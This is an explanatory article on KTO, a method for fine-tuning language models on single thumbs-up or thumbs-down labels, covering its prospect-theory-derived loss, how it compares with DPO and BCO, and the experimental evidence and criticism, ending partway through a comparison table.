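# KTO and the argument that thumbs-up or thumbs-down labels are enough to align a language model

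## How KTO learns from single thumbs-up or thumbs-down labels

Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) trains a language model on feedback about single answers. Each training example consists of a prompt, one answer, and a label of desirable or undesirable, much like a thumbs-up or thumbs-down in a chatbot. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) proposed it in *KTO* as an alternative to methods that need pairwise preferences, which are judgments about which of two answers to the same prompt is better. KTO is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, and the form of its training objective comes from their theory of how people value gains and losses.

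Unpaired binary labels are attractive because many organisations already have them. To get a pairwise preference, a developer usually has to generate two answers to one prompt and pay someone to read both, whereas binary labels can come from ordinary business records. In *Better, Cheaper, Faster LLM Alignment with KTO*, Ethayarajh gives the example of customer interactions, which a company can mark desirable if they led to a sale and undesirable if they did not. KTO remains in use. Hugging Face's *KTO Trainer* implements it in the open-source training library TRL, and *MR-Align* (2025) uses it to make reasoning models more factual.

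### Training on comparisons

A language model trained only on internet text is good at continuing text, but it doesn't necessarily answer well. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the training steps that later methods shorten. OpenAI hired 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers to prompts. The team then trained a model to imitate such answers, using about 13,000 prompts, a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Next, the contractors ranked model-written answers to some 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer a contractor would prefer. Finally, the language model produced new answers, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted the language model towards higher scores. The contractors preferred the answers of a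 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters.

A ranking has no units, so the reward model needs a rule that links scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and also serves to rate players from the results of their games. It sets the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B at

P(A preferred to B) = σ(R(A) − R(B))

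where R is the reward of an answer and σ is the logistic function, σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Adding 100 to both rewards changes nothing. Comparisons therefore tell the reward model how far apart two answers to a prompt are, and leave open how good either of them is.

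The reinforcement-learning step maximises this reward minus a penalty for drifting from the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before the step began. The penalty is a coefficient β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Without the penalty, the model could produce strange text for which the reward model's scores are unreliable.

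### Why DPO needs two answers to one prompt

Reinforcement learning on language models is slow and often unstable. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip it, along with the separate reward model. Their method, DPO, starts from the fact that the penalised objective has an exact solution. For any reward R, the best possible model multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by exp(R/β), then rescales the results so that they sum to one. Turning that equation round gives the reward in terms of the model:

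R(x, y) = β · r(x, y) + β · log Z(x)

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, and r(x, y) is the implied reward, which is the logarithm of how many times as likely the answer is under the trained model as under the reference model. An implied reward of 0 means no change, and one of 7 means the answer has become about 1,100 times as likely. Z(x) is the rescaling factor for the prompt. Computing it would mean summing over every answer the model could give to x, which is infeasible.

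With two answers to the same prompt the difficulty disappears. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between their rewards, log Z(x) is the same in both, and it cancels. What remains is a loss (a number that training tries to make small) that needs nothing beyond the two models' probabilities:

DPO loss = −log σ(β · r(x, preferred) − β · r(x, rejected))

Suppose β is 0.1 and the implied rewards are 7 for the preferred answer and 3 for the rejected one. The loss is −log σ(0.4), or about 0.51. Implied rewards of −3 and −7 give the same loss, even though both answers have become less likely than they were at the start, because the loss depends only on the gap between the rewards. Each update raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with larger updates the worse the model ranks the pair. Rafailov and colleagues report that a version without this weighting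 can make the model degenerate.

A thumbs-up applies to only one answer, so there is no second reward to subtract, and the unknown log Z(x) stays in the equation. The label alone doesn't determine how high the implied reward should be. A method that learns from such labels therefore needs a baseline that doesn't come from a second answer. The idea for KTO's baseline comes from prospect theory.

### What KTO borrows from prospect theory

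Prospect theory describes how people choose when outcomes are uncertain. *Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025) illustrates it with a gamble that pays $100 with 80% probability and loses $100 with 20% probability. The gamble's expected value is 0.8 × $100 − 0.2 × $100 = $60, yet most people would give it up for far less than $60.

Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, account for such choices with a value function. People judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from some reference point, such as what they have now, and not by the total wealth it leaves them with. Their sensitivity diminishes with distance from that point, so the step from $0 to $100 matters more than the step from $1,000 to $1,100. They are also loss-averse: a loss weighs more than a gain of the same size. For an outcome z and a reference point z₀, the function is

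v(z) = (z − z₀)^α for gains

v(z) = −λ · (z₀ − z)^α for losses

An α below 1 produces diminishing sensitivity, and a λ above 1 produces loss aversion. Tversky and Kahneman estimated both for 25 graduate students and found medians of 0.88 for α and 2.25 for λ. Someone with those coefficients who took the stated probabilities at face value would trade the gamble above for about $30. The sample was small, but Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024) pooled 607 published estimates of λ in *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* and found a slightly lower mean of 1.955.

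The full theory also describes how people distort probabilities, for instance by overweighting small ones. Ethayarajh and colleagues leave this part out of KTO because users never see the probabilities of a model's possible answers (Liu and colleagues later put it back in). They also concede that a value function fitted to monetary gambles almost certainly doesn't describe how people judge text. The psychology is therefore better read as the source of KTO's design than as evidence for it, and the case for KTO has to rest on how well it trains models.

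### The KTO loss

KTO puts the implied reward r where prospect theory has dollars. An answer counts as a gain if its implied reward lies above a reference point z₀, and as a loss if it lies below. The power function with its exponent α proved numerically unstable in training, so Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced it with the logistic function σ. This keeps diminishing sensitivity on both sides, since σ is steepest in the middle and flattens out towards each end. Unlike the original it has a ceiling and a floor, and it treats gains and losses alike. Any asymmetry comes from two separate weights, λ_D for desirable answers and λ_U for undesirable ones. The loss for one example is

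desirable answer: λ_D · (1 − σ(β · (r − z₀)))

undesirable answer: λ_U · (1 − σ(β · (z₀ − r)))

and the training objective is the average over the data. Lifting r above z₀ shrinks the loss on a desirable answer. Pushing r below z₀ shrinks it on an undesirable one. No second answer to the same prompt appears in either line.

The coefficient β sets how soon the value levels off. An answer 5 units above the reference point gets 62% of the maximum value when β is 0.1, and 92% when β is 0.5. In practice, β also controls how far the model drifts from the reference model, as in DPO. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest values between 0.01 and 0.1 for larger models that have already had SFT, and between 0.1 and 1 for smaller models that have not.

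KTO defines z₀ as the KL divergence between the trained model and the reference model. This equals the average implied reward of the trained model's own answers, so a desirable answer only counts as a gain if training has raised its probability by more than that of the model's typical output. This baseline is meant to stop crude changes from reducing the loss. Suppose the desirable answers in a data set happen to be cheerful, and the model starts making cheerful text more likely everywhere. The implied reward of the desirable answers rises, but so does the baseline, and the loss hardly changes. To reduce the loss, the model has to learn what sets the desirable answers apart. The training software treats z₀ as a fixed number at each step, so the model cannot reduce its loss by shifting the baseline directly.

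In theory, this baseline also removes the obstacle that ties DPO to pairs. If z₀ is an average over answers to the same prompt, log Z(x) appears in both r and z₀ and cancels in r − z₀. Ethayarajh and colleagues place DPO in the same family of losses as KTO, which they call human-aware losses. DPO uses the single rejected answer as its reference point, while KTO uses an average over all the answers the model might have produced. But the cancellation requires a separate baseline for every prompt, which KTO does not have in practice.

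### Estimating the reference point

Computing z₀ exactly would require sampling fresh answers from the model throughout training, which is slow, so KTO estimates it from each small batch of training examples. It shifts the answers in the batch by one place, so that the first prompt is paired with the second answer, the second prompt with the third, and so on. It then computes the implied reward of each mismatched pair and uses the average as the reference point for the whole batch. If the mismatched pairs in a batch of four had implied rewards of 3, 5, −1 and 1, z₀ would be 2.

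The correctly matched answers would make a poor baseline. People often chose them as clear examples of good or bad output, so their implied rewards tend to be unusually high or unusually low. Mismatching prompts and answers avoids this with one extra pass through the model. It also makes the estimate less accurate, because the model would never answer a request for a poem with an explanation of tax law. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge the bias, but argue that people too would judge an answer against whatever outputs they had recently seen, relevant or not. This analogy gives no reason to think the estimate is close.

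A true KL divergence is never negative, but an average over a handful of mismatched pairs can be, so KTO clamps the estimate at zero. For example, if the implied rewards in a batch are −3, 1, −2 and 0, their average is −1 and the software uses 0. Ethayarajh and colleagues note that the clamp makes the estimate less variable but biases it upwards. A batch of one example cannot form a mismatched pair, and Hugging Face recommends at least four examples per step because the estimate is poor below that. In one common situation, the model has just gone through SFT on the same answers that KTO will treat as desirable. z₀ then quickly falls towards zero, so a developer can skip the estimate and set z₀ to zero.

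### A worked example

With β = 0.1, a reference point of 2, and both weights equal to 1, an answer with an implied reward of 7 lies 5 above the reference point. Multiplying by β gives 0.5, and σ(0.5) is about 0.62. If the label is desirable, the loss is 1 − 0.62, or 0.38. If the label is undesirable, the sign flips, σ(−0.5) is about 0.38, and the loss is 0.62. Training makes the answer more likely in the first case and less likely in the second.

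How strongly the example moves the model depends on the slope of the loss. Differentiating it shows that the push on the answer's log-probability is proportional to

λ · β · σ(β · (r − z₀)) · (1 − σ(β · (r − z₀)))

with λ standing for whichever weight applies. The product of the two σ terms peaks at 0.25 when r equals z₀ and falls towards zero on both sides. With the same β and reference point as before:

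| Implied reward | Loss if desirable | Loss if undesirable | Size of update, as share of the maximum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −38 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 7% |
| −18 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 42% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 100% |
| 7 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 94% |
| 22 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 42% |
| 42 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 7% |

Implied rewards can easily reach this size because they add up over the tokens (words or pieces of words) in an answer. A shift of 0.1 per token comes to 40 over an answer of 400 tokens.

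In the bottom row, the model has already made a desirable answer much more likely, so there is little left to learn from it. In the top row, the model has made a desirable answer far less likely and the loss is close to its maximum, yet the example barely changes the model. DPO, by contrast, updates most on the pairs that the model orders most wrongly. Ethayarajh and colleagues see KTO's behaviour as some protection against mislabelled examples, but admit that it could also lead KTO to neglect examples that are correct and hard to learn.

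KTO generally needs a higher learning rate than DPO. Ethayarajh and colleagues put the difference at a factor of 2 to 10 and recommend starting at 5 × 10⁻⁶, while Hugging Face advises staying at or below 1 × 10⁻⁶ for most models when β is 0.1.

### Unequal numbers of good and bad answers

Labels from real use need not come in equal numbers, and KTO handles this through the two weights. If n_D and n_U are the numbers of desirable and undesirable examples, Ethayarajh and colleagues advise choosing the weights so that

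(λ_D · n_D) / (λ_U · n_U) lies between 1 and 1.5

With one desirable answer for every ten undesirable ones, λ_U stays at 1 and λ_D is set between 10 and 15. This range comes from experiments, not from the theory. Hugging Face gives a narrower range, in which the total weight on desirable answers is 1 to 4/3 times the total weight on undesirable ones. That would put λ_D between 10 and about 13.3 here.

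The rule is an awkward fit for a method named after Kahneman and Tversky. Both weights default to 1, so KTO has no loss aversion on balanced data. Where the rule departs from equal weighting, it favours desirable answers, the opposite of prospect theory's coefficient of 2.25 on losses. Ethayarajh and colleagues suspect that most benchmarks reward producing good answers more than avoiding bad ones, and they suggest weighting undesirable answers more heavily for tasks such as preventing toxic output. By default, KTO keeps prospect theory's reference point and diminishing sensitivity, but users must adjust the weights to add loss aversion.

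A developer who has only pairwise preferences can still use KTO by splitting each pair and marking the preferred answer desirable and the rejected one undesirable. Hugging Face's software does this automatically, and Ethayarajh and colleagues did it to the preference data in their own experiments. They call the assumption behind this split naive. The preferred answer gets a thumbs-up even when both answers are bad, and the rejected one gets a thumbs-down even when both are good.

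## The case that unpaired labels are enough

Ethayarajh and colleagues designed KTO on the assumption that a thumbs-up carries less information than a comparison, and hoped that the much larger supply of thumbs-ups would make up for it. In their experiments, KTO matched or beat DPO even when both methods trained on the same answers, with no additional data to compensate for the weaker signal.

Ethayarajh makes the argument about supply most directly, in his announcement of KTO for Contextual AI, a company that sells customised language models. Only a handful of public data sets contain human preferences over text, and they are generic. A company that wants a model to judge the state of the Italian economy would have to pay professionals to compare pairs of answers, or use its own employees' time. But it already has sales records. Ethayarajh doesn't estimate the saving or how many such records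 are worth one expert comparison, and the announcement is also an advertisement. His point about cost is still hard to dispute, but it leaves open how much a model can learn from the cheaper data.

### Rewards of only +1 and −1

The first sign that crude labels might be enough came from an experiment that didn't use KTO. Ethayarajh and colleagues suspected that the shape of a loss matters as much as the data, and they defined a class of "human-aware losses" to test this. A loss belongs to the class if it measures an answer's implied reward against a reference point, never assigns a lower value to a higher reward, and gives diminishing returns to gains. The class includes KTO, DPO, and PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), the reinforcement-learning algorithm that OpenAI used to train on human feedback. Despite the name, the team doesn't claim that such a loss captures how people behave.

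PPO normally needs a reward model and a stream of fresh answers. The team's offline version used neither. It trained on a fixed set of answers, with a reward of +1 for every preferred answer and −1 for every rejected one. They compared it with DPO and with two methods outside the class, SLiC and conditional SFT. SLiC also learns from pairs. Conditional SFT trains a model to imitate good and bad answers preceded by different markers, then prompts it with the marker for good ones.

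The test covered four Pythia models with 1.4 to 12 billion parameters and three Llama models with 7, 13 and 30 billion. All seven were trained on a mixture of three public preference data sets. GPT-4 then compared each model's answers with the answers people had preferred in the original data, so a win rate of 50% means that GPT-4 chose the model's answers as often as the human-preferred ones.

Offline PPO did as well as DPO on every model except Llama-30B, where it was clearly worse. So a loss computed on one answer at a time could usually match one that compares two. But many of these ties are weak evidence, because feedback training improved very little on SFT alone in models of up to 7 billion parameters, which left almost no room for one method to beat another. Only Llama-13B and Llama-30B reached a win rate of 50%, and of those two, offline PPO matched DPO only on Llama-13B. Offline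 PPO was also unstable and sensitive to its settings, which led the team to look for a better loss for the same kind of label.

### KTO against DPO on the same answers

For the main comparison, the team split each pair into two labelled answers and repeated the seven-model test. SFT followed by KTO performed as well as SFT followed by DPO at every size. Without SFT, KTO beat DPO on all three Llama models, significantly at 7 and 30 billion parameters, and the two methods did not differ significantly on Pythia.

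Some of KTO's lead without SFT reflects a weakness of DPO. Models trained with DPO but no SFT tended to ramble and invent further turns of the conversation, whereas KTO kept answers roughly the same length. Llama-13B and Llama-30B did about as well with KTO alone as with SFT and KTO together, so a developer with a good enough starting model could skip SFT.

The widest gap between the methods came from Zephyr, a chat model built on Mistral-7B. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained it for one pass on UltraFeedback, a data set of AI-generated judgments, and also tried a version of KTO that saw only one answer from each pair:

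| Training | General knowledge (MMLU) | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Coding (HumanEval) | Hard reasoning (BBH) | Multilingual questions (TydiQA) | Win rate (AlpacaEval 2) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SFT only | 57.2 | 39.0 | 30.1 | 46.3 | 36.3 | 6.4 |
| DPO | 58.2 | 40.0 | 30.1 | 44.1 | 36.5 | 7.8 |
| KTO | 58.6 | 53.5 | 30.9 | 52.6 | 31.2 | 12.5 |
| KTO, one answer per prompt | 58.0 | 50.0 | 30.7 | 49.9 | 37.7 | 11.6 |

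The 13.5-point lead on GSM8K is the most striking result, but it isn't typical. Scores on general knowledge and coding barely changed, and standard KTO did worse than SFT alone on TydiQA. The lead also depends on KTO's settings. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 cut the GSM8K score to 45.0, and doubling the weight on desirable answers cut it to 43.0.

One variant of KTO kept the binary labels but replaced the S-shaped value function with the curve that DPO uses, which keeps making large updates on examples the model gets badly wrong. Scores fell to 42.5 on GSM8K and 43.2 on BBH, both close to DPO's. This suggests that binary labels worked roughly as well as comparisons, and that most of KTO's advantage on these two tests came from the shape of its loss. A method that applied the same shape to pairs might gain as much.

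For a human evaluation, the team trained Mistral-7B with each method on OpenAssistant, a public set of conversations, and sampled 256 test prompts. Dropping questions that needed specialist knowledge left 214 comparisons per method. The judges preferred the KTO model's answer to the data set's own answer 72.9% of the time, against 62.1% for DPO, a statistically significant difference. With GPT-4 as the judge, the figures were 65.2% and 60.0%, which is not a significant difference, and its verdicts matched individual human ones only about two-thirds of the time. The human result is the best evidence that KTO can beat DPO, but it comes from one model and one data set.

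These results date from 2024, and newer models have since replaced every model tested. In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared KTO, DPO and other methods on the more recent Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B. They trained on one kind of task, such as summarizing Reddit posts, and tested on another, such as summarizing news articles. How they adapted the model to the new task often mattered more than which preference-tuning method they used. They also got KTO's labels by splitting pairs, as in the earlier work.

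### Labels that began as comparisons

Every training set in the original KTO experiments started out as preference data, so "desirable" usually meant only that an answer had won a comparison. Ethayarajh and colleagues recognized that KTO might have been benefiting from the pairs and tried to remove them.

The cleaner test trained KTO on only one answer per prompt. On UltraFeedback this halved the data, and KTO still scored 50.0 on GSM8K against DPO's 40.0. OpenAssistant often has several answers to a prompt, so keeping only one removed 72% of the training data. With GPT-4 as judge, the win rate was 63.1% for this reduced version, 65.2% for KTO trained on all the answers, and 60.0% for DPO. The 90% confidence intervals extend nearly four points either way and overlap, so the safe reading is that KTO kept up with DPO on little more than a quarter of the answers. Of the two KTO models, human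 judges evaluated only the one trained on all the answers.

In another test, the team randomly discarded up to 90% of the desirable answers before training Llama-7B. At 90%, ten undesirable answers remained for each desirable one, and the team raised the weight on desirable answers to 13.33 to compensate. KTO still outperformed DPO. Llama-7B is a weak test, though, because it falls in the size range where feedback training added so little to SFT.

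A later experiment makes the loss of good examples look more harmful. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (Jindal, Sang and colleagues, 2025) adapted KTO to a diffusion language model, which refines a whole answer in parallel instead of writing it from left to right. On two data sets, an AI judge preferred the trained model to the original 65.9% and 62.3% of the time. But when the researchers removed part of the training data and reweighted the rest, losing desirable answers hurt performance far more than losing undesirable ones, which matters for a product whose users mostly give feedback when they want to complain.

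The tests with one answer per prompt show that KTO doesn't need both answers during training. They can't show that the labels would have been as good without a comparison, because the annotators chose between two answers, while a user who clicks thumbs-up usually has only one in view.

Comparisons also control for the difficulty of the prompt, since each pair has one winner and one loser however hard the question is. In ordinary use, hard questions would tend to get more thumbs-downs than easy ones, so a label would partly reflect the question's difficulty. KTO's reference point doesn't correct for this because it is the same for a whole batch. These experiments didn't test KTO on this problem, because dropping answers at random from a set of pairs keeps the labels balanced across easy and hard questions.

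### Labels that never were comparisons

Computer code offers a fairer test, because whether a program passes its tests doesn't depend on any other program. In *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization*, Nechnech, Kim and colleagues (2026) sampled eight solutions to each programming problem from the model they were training, ran them, and kept at most one that passed and one that failed. They trained three coding models with KTO and with DPO. Across seven benchmarks, the two methods never differed by more than 2.4 percentage points on the same model, and neither was consistently ahead.

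Splitting the label into finer pieces raised the score more than switching from pairs to single labels did. Nechnech and colleagues tested each function in a program separately and added those results to KTO, which raised the 3-billion-parameter model's score on LiveCodeBench, one of the harder benchmarks, from 11.6% to 12.7%. DPO had scored 11.2%. These gains are small, but the experiment supports the claim that labels with no comparison behind them can match pairs when the labels are close to facts, as test results are, and less vague than a person's thumbs-up.

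Clicks are closer to the business data in Contextual AI's pitch. *ToolRec* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used KTO to improve the follow-up requests suggested by the phone maker OPPO's assistant. A set of suggestions counted as desirable if the user clicked on any of them and undesirable otherwise. The team left DPO out because collecting both a clicked and an unclicked set for an identical conversation was impractical.

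In a live test in April 2026, each version of the model handled 5% of the traffic. KTO raised the click-through rate from 30.95% to 31.67%, while SFT barely changed it. The share of suggestions that an AI judge considered relevant fell from 97.1% to 95.6%, though SFT caused a similar drop. Luo and colleagues also found that raw clicks were unreliable for users who rarely click on anything, because they ignore good suggestions too. Adjusting the weights for each user's habits, and giving extra weight to clicks that triggered a phone function, raised the rate to 31.98%.

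OPPO's test shows that KTO can improve a real product for which pairs are hard to get. It doesn't show that clicks are as good as pairs would have been, because the comparison didn't include DPO. Not every kind of everyday feedback helps, either. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) used KTO to train two models on users' positive and negative reactions in chat logs. Mistral-7B improved, but Vicuna-7B barely changed on one benchmark and got worse on a harder one.

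### Why a weaker signal might do as well

KTO performed well even with less data than DPO, so the amount of data can't fully explain its results. Ethayarajh and colleagues think that KTO handles bad feedback better, partly because it hardly updates on answers with extreme implied rewards, which may be mislabelled.

KTO can underfit by neglecting hard but correct examples along with mislabelled ones. To prevent this, the KTO paper suggests a lower β and more passes over the data. Halving β from 0.1 to 0.05 raises the update on an answer 40 units from the reference point from 7% of the maximum to 42%. But mislabelled answers at that distance also gain influence, because the loss doesn't distinguish them from hard examples.

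The team also argues that a model could predict people's preferences perfectly without maximising the value they get. Adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt leaves all comparisons between the answers unchanged, but it changes the value that KTO's value function gives each one. The team uses this to explain why KTO's lead was larger with human judges than with GPT-4. However, the proof keeps the reference point fixed when the rewards change. In KTO's ideal form, the reference point is an average over answers to the same prompt, so it would shift by the same amount as the rewards and the values would stay the same.

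Their most concrete argument concerns people who disagree. Suppose annotators compare answers A and B to one prompt, and a share p of them, more than half, prefers A. DPO's loss is lowest when the probability it assigns to A beating B equals p. Solving for the trained model gives

odds of A over B after training = (p / (1 − p))^(1/β) × odds of A over B in the reference model

At a β of 0.1 the exponent is 10, so a 60% majority for A multiplies the odds of A over B by 1.5^10, or about 58. If the reference model made B more than 58 times as likely as A, even a perfectly trained DPO model would produce B more often. With a 51% majority the multiplier is only about 1.5, so a reference model that favoured B by slightly more than 1.5 to 1 would have the same effect.

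A ratio of 58 to 1 requires only a small difference per token. Over a 400-token answer, an average difference of 0.01 in log-probability per token produces a ratio of about 55 to 1.

KTO's optimum, by contrast, is a model that always gives answer A, however narrow the majority and whatever the reference model favoured. After the split into binary labels, A is desirable in a share p of its examples and undesirable in the rest, and B is the reverse. With equal weights, the opposing pushes on each answer partly cancel, leaving a net push up on A and down on B, both proportional to 2p − 1. This factor is 0.2 for a 60% majority and 0.02 for a 51% majority, but it is positive for any majority. In practice, training would stop short of the optimum, because the updates shrink as the implied rewards become extreme.

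Whether siding with the majority is an advantage depends on why people disagree. If the question has a correct answer and some annotators were careless, the majority is probably right, and KTO's optimum is the better one. If the disagreement is about taste or values, a group of 49% gets nothing. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that siding with the majority conflicts with many theories of fairness, such as John Rawls's, which gives priority to the worst-off. They also worry that users' preferences could grow more alike as people adapt to the models they use. But they argue that cheap labels make it easier to gather feedback from under-represented groups and to train different models for different users. DPO isn't a fair compromise either, because the share it leaves to the minority depends on what the reference model happened to favour.

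### The authors' advice on choosing a method

Ethayarajh and colleagues expect no single loss to be best in every case. They call KTO the natural choice when feedback is already binary, especially when one label far outnumbers the other. If a developer has pairwise preferences with little noise and few contradictions, they say DPO should work better, because KTO risks underfitting. If the preferences are noisy or contradictory enough, KTO should work better.

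"KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization" suggests that most public preference data is noisy because it pools the judgments of many people who probably disagree, and that the AI-generated judgments in UltraFeedback are noisy too. That would explain the paper's results, but it's an inference, because the paper does not measure how noisy each data set was or check whether KTO's lead grew with the noise. A more direct test would start from clean, consistent comparisons, add a known share of errors, and find the point at which KTO overtakes DPO.

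## The case that comparisons carry more, or that KTO wastes its labels

KTO's critics disagree about its weakness. Some argue that comparing two answers provides information that single labels can't, so a developer who collects only thumbs-up or thumbs-down labels loses that information whatever the training method. Others think the labels are adequate and the problem is KTO's loss function, which a developer could fix by changing a few lines of code. A test in which DPO beats KTO is consistent with both views.

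### What a comparison adds to a label

Suppose one prompt has three answers, with quality scores of 9, 7 and 3 on a ten-point scale. A lenient rater approves answers scoring 6 or above, and a strict rater approves only those scoring 8 or above.

| Answer | Quality | Lenient rater | Strict rater |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 9 | thumbs-up | thumbs-up |
| B | 7 | thumbs-up | thumbs-down |
| C | 3 | thumbs-down | thumbs-down |

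If asked to compare A, B and C, both raters would put A above B and B above C. Their labels lose part of this order, because the lenient rater gives A and B the same label and the strict rater gives B and C the same label. B also gets one label of each kind, although the raters agree about how good it is. The result of a comparison doesn't depend on how strict the rater is or how hard the prompt is.

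Labels miss a larger share of the ranking as the number of answers grows. If a rater approves k of n answers, the labels order k × (n − k) of the n × (n − 1)/2 pairs. That is at most 2 of 3 pairs for three answers and 25 of 45 for ten. The labels don't order pairs in which both answers are approved or both are rejected. As a model improves, more of its answers will get a thumbs-up, and the labels will do less to separate them.

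Labels do better than comparisons when both answers are bad. If the answers have quality 3 and 2, both raters give each a thumbs-down, and KTO makes both less likely. In a comparison, the answer with quality 3 wins, and DPO favours it. Even a good winner can become less likely under DPO, because the loss depends only on the relative probability of the two answers. Afanasyev and Iov (2026), in *SLIME*, call this "unlearning", and their own loss includes a term that directly raises the preferred answer's probability.

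However, learning an absolute level may have a drawback. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (2025) shows that adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a prompt changes a loss computed on one answer at a time, but not a pairwise loss. A model trained with a single-answer loss therefore has to learn the right level for each prompt as well as the right order of answers. The two tasks compete when the model has little spare capacity, and the paper gives this as the reason its single-answer methods did worse than its pairwise ones. The argument should apply to KTO, which uses the same reference point for a whole batch of prompts, but it implies that the disadvantage shrinks as models grow.

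*Which Prompts Make The Difference?* (2023) describes the common view that comparisons are less subjective and more consistent than absolute ratings, and traces the practice of comparing to the psychologist Louis Thurstone. But the two formats don't measure quite the same thing. For *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), annotators scored answers from 1 to 7, either one at a time or in pairs. The rankings implied by the two sets of scores disagreed on 58% of 500 comparisons, which the paper attributes to annotators attending to different qualities in each case. So when a developer splits a pair into a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down, as in KTO's original experiments, those labels may differ from the ones people would have given each answer alone.

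Comparisons can be the worse format when the judge is an AI. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) reports that AI judges comparing two answers often chose the weaker one if it was more assertive or wordier, and that they exaggerated small differences. Scoring each answer separately was more robust.

Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *As Simple as Fine-Tuning*, measured how much a model gains from seeing both answers to a prompt. Their method, BNF, learns from single labelled answers, as KTO does. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct several times, each time hiding one answer from a different share of the pairs, and tested it on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 demanding user requests, and on school mathematics:

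| Pairs left intact | Win rate (Arena-Hard) | School mathematics (GSM8K) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 36.1 | 78.5 |
| 0% | 48.4 | 80.1 |
| 25% | 49.7 | 77.9 |
| 50% | 51.4 | 76.4 |
| 100% | 52.1 | 77.0 |

When one answer was hidden from every pair, the model kept about three-quarters of its gain on Arena-Hard. Hiding those answers also halved the training data, so the lost quarter of the gain may have little to do with pairing.

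### When good and bad labels come from different prompts

Mao and colleagues hid answers at random, so good and bad labels remained evenly spread across prompts. Labels from real use may be spread unevenly, and Jung, Han and colleagues (2024) tested that case in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*. The paper proposes Binary Classifier Optimization (BCO), a rival to KTO that also learns from unpaired binary labels.

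In one experiment they varied how unevenly thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels were split between two kinds of prompt, ShareGPT conversations and FLAN instruction tasks. When the FLAN prompts came mostly with thumbs-downs, the model did worse on them after KTO than after SFT alone. The same happened with BCO when they switched off its correction for uneven prompts, so KTO's particular loss wasn't the cause. Presumably both methods reduced their loss partly by making typical answers to FLAN prompts less likely, including good ones.

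A second experiment came closer to ordinary use. The team took GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers from UltraFeedback and gave a thumbs-up only to those with the top helpfulness score. Chat prompts got a balance of labels, while FLAN and question-answering prompts got far fewer thumbs-ups. The team built two more data sets the same way from Llama 2 chat models' answers, and KTO failed to improve StableLM-2-1.6B, a small model, on either one. Jung and colleagues suspect that KTO needs a stronger starting model to cope with such a mismatch.

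Their correction reweights the thumbs-down examples. A small classifier looks only at the prompt and estimates the probability q that its answer got a thumbs-up. Each thumbs-down then gets the weight

q / (1 − q)

Suppose 100 writing prompts have 80 thumbs-ups and 20 thumbs-downs, and 100 coding prompts have the reverse. A thumbs-down on writing gets a weight of 4, and one on coding gets 0.25. The weighted thumbs-downs total 80 for writing and 20 for coding, the same mix as the thumbs-ups. In the GPT-3.5 Turbo experiment, adding this reweighting to the rest of BCO raised StableLM's win rate against GPT-3.5 Turbo from 13.75% to 16.16%.

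Hugging Face's *BCO Trainer* includes the correction as an option, but by default it keeps the weights between 0.5 and 10. In the example, coding would then make up a third of the weighted thumbs-downs and a fifth of the thumbs-ups.

Even when reweighting works as intended, it evens out the mix of prompts without supplying a second answer to any of them. Because the classifier uses only the prompt, it can't correct for some raters being stricter than others. Reweighting also gives the least weight to complaints about the tasks the model does worst, though those may be the tasks a developer most wants to improve.

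### How BCO uses the same labels

The version of the paper that Jung and colleagues published in July 2025 defines BCO without the reweighting and concentrates on the loss. BCO trains the language model as a classifier that sorts good answers from bad ones, using the scaled implied reward s = β · r as its score. The loss for one example is

desirable answer: −log σ(s − δ)

undesirable answer: −log σ(δ − s)

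where the reference point δ lies halfway between the average score of desirable answers and the average score of undesirable ones. The software smooths δ over successive training steps.

This loss has a direct link to DPO. Take a preferred and a rejected answer to the same prompt, and let a be the preferred answer's score minus δ, and b be δ minus the rejected answer's score. Then

(1 + e^(−a)) · (1 + e^(−b)) = 1 + e^(−(a + b)) + e^(−a) + e^(−b)

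The logarithm of the left side is BCO's loss on the two answers. The logarithm of the first two terms on the right is DPO's loss on the pair, because δ cancels in a + b. The remaining terms are positive, so BCO's loss is always larger. When BCO's loss is small, DPO's loss must be small too, even though BCO never compares the two answers.

With β at 0.1 and implied rewards of 7 and 3, DPO's loss is 0.51. BCO's is 1.26 if δ is zero, and 1.20 if δ is halfway between the two rewards, the value that brings the losses closest. The bound is loose here and tightens only as the model separates good answers from bad. The bound also assumes that the desirable and undesirable answers respond to the same mix of prompts, which is why the 2024 version needed the reweighting.

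In practice, the biggest difference between BCO and KTO is how they treat examples that the model gets badly wrong. For a desirable answer, the weights on the update are:

| Scaled reward, relative to the reference point | BCO | KTO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −5 | 0.993 | 0.007 |
| −2 | 0.881 | 0.105 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
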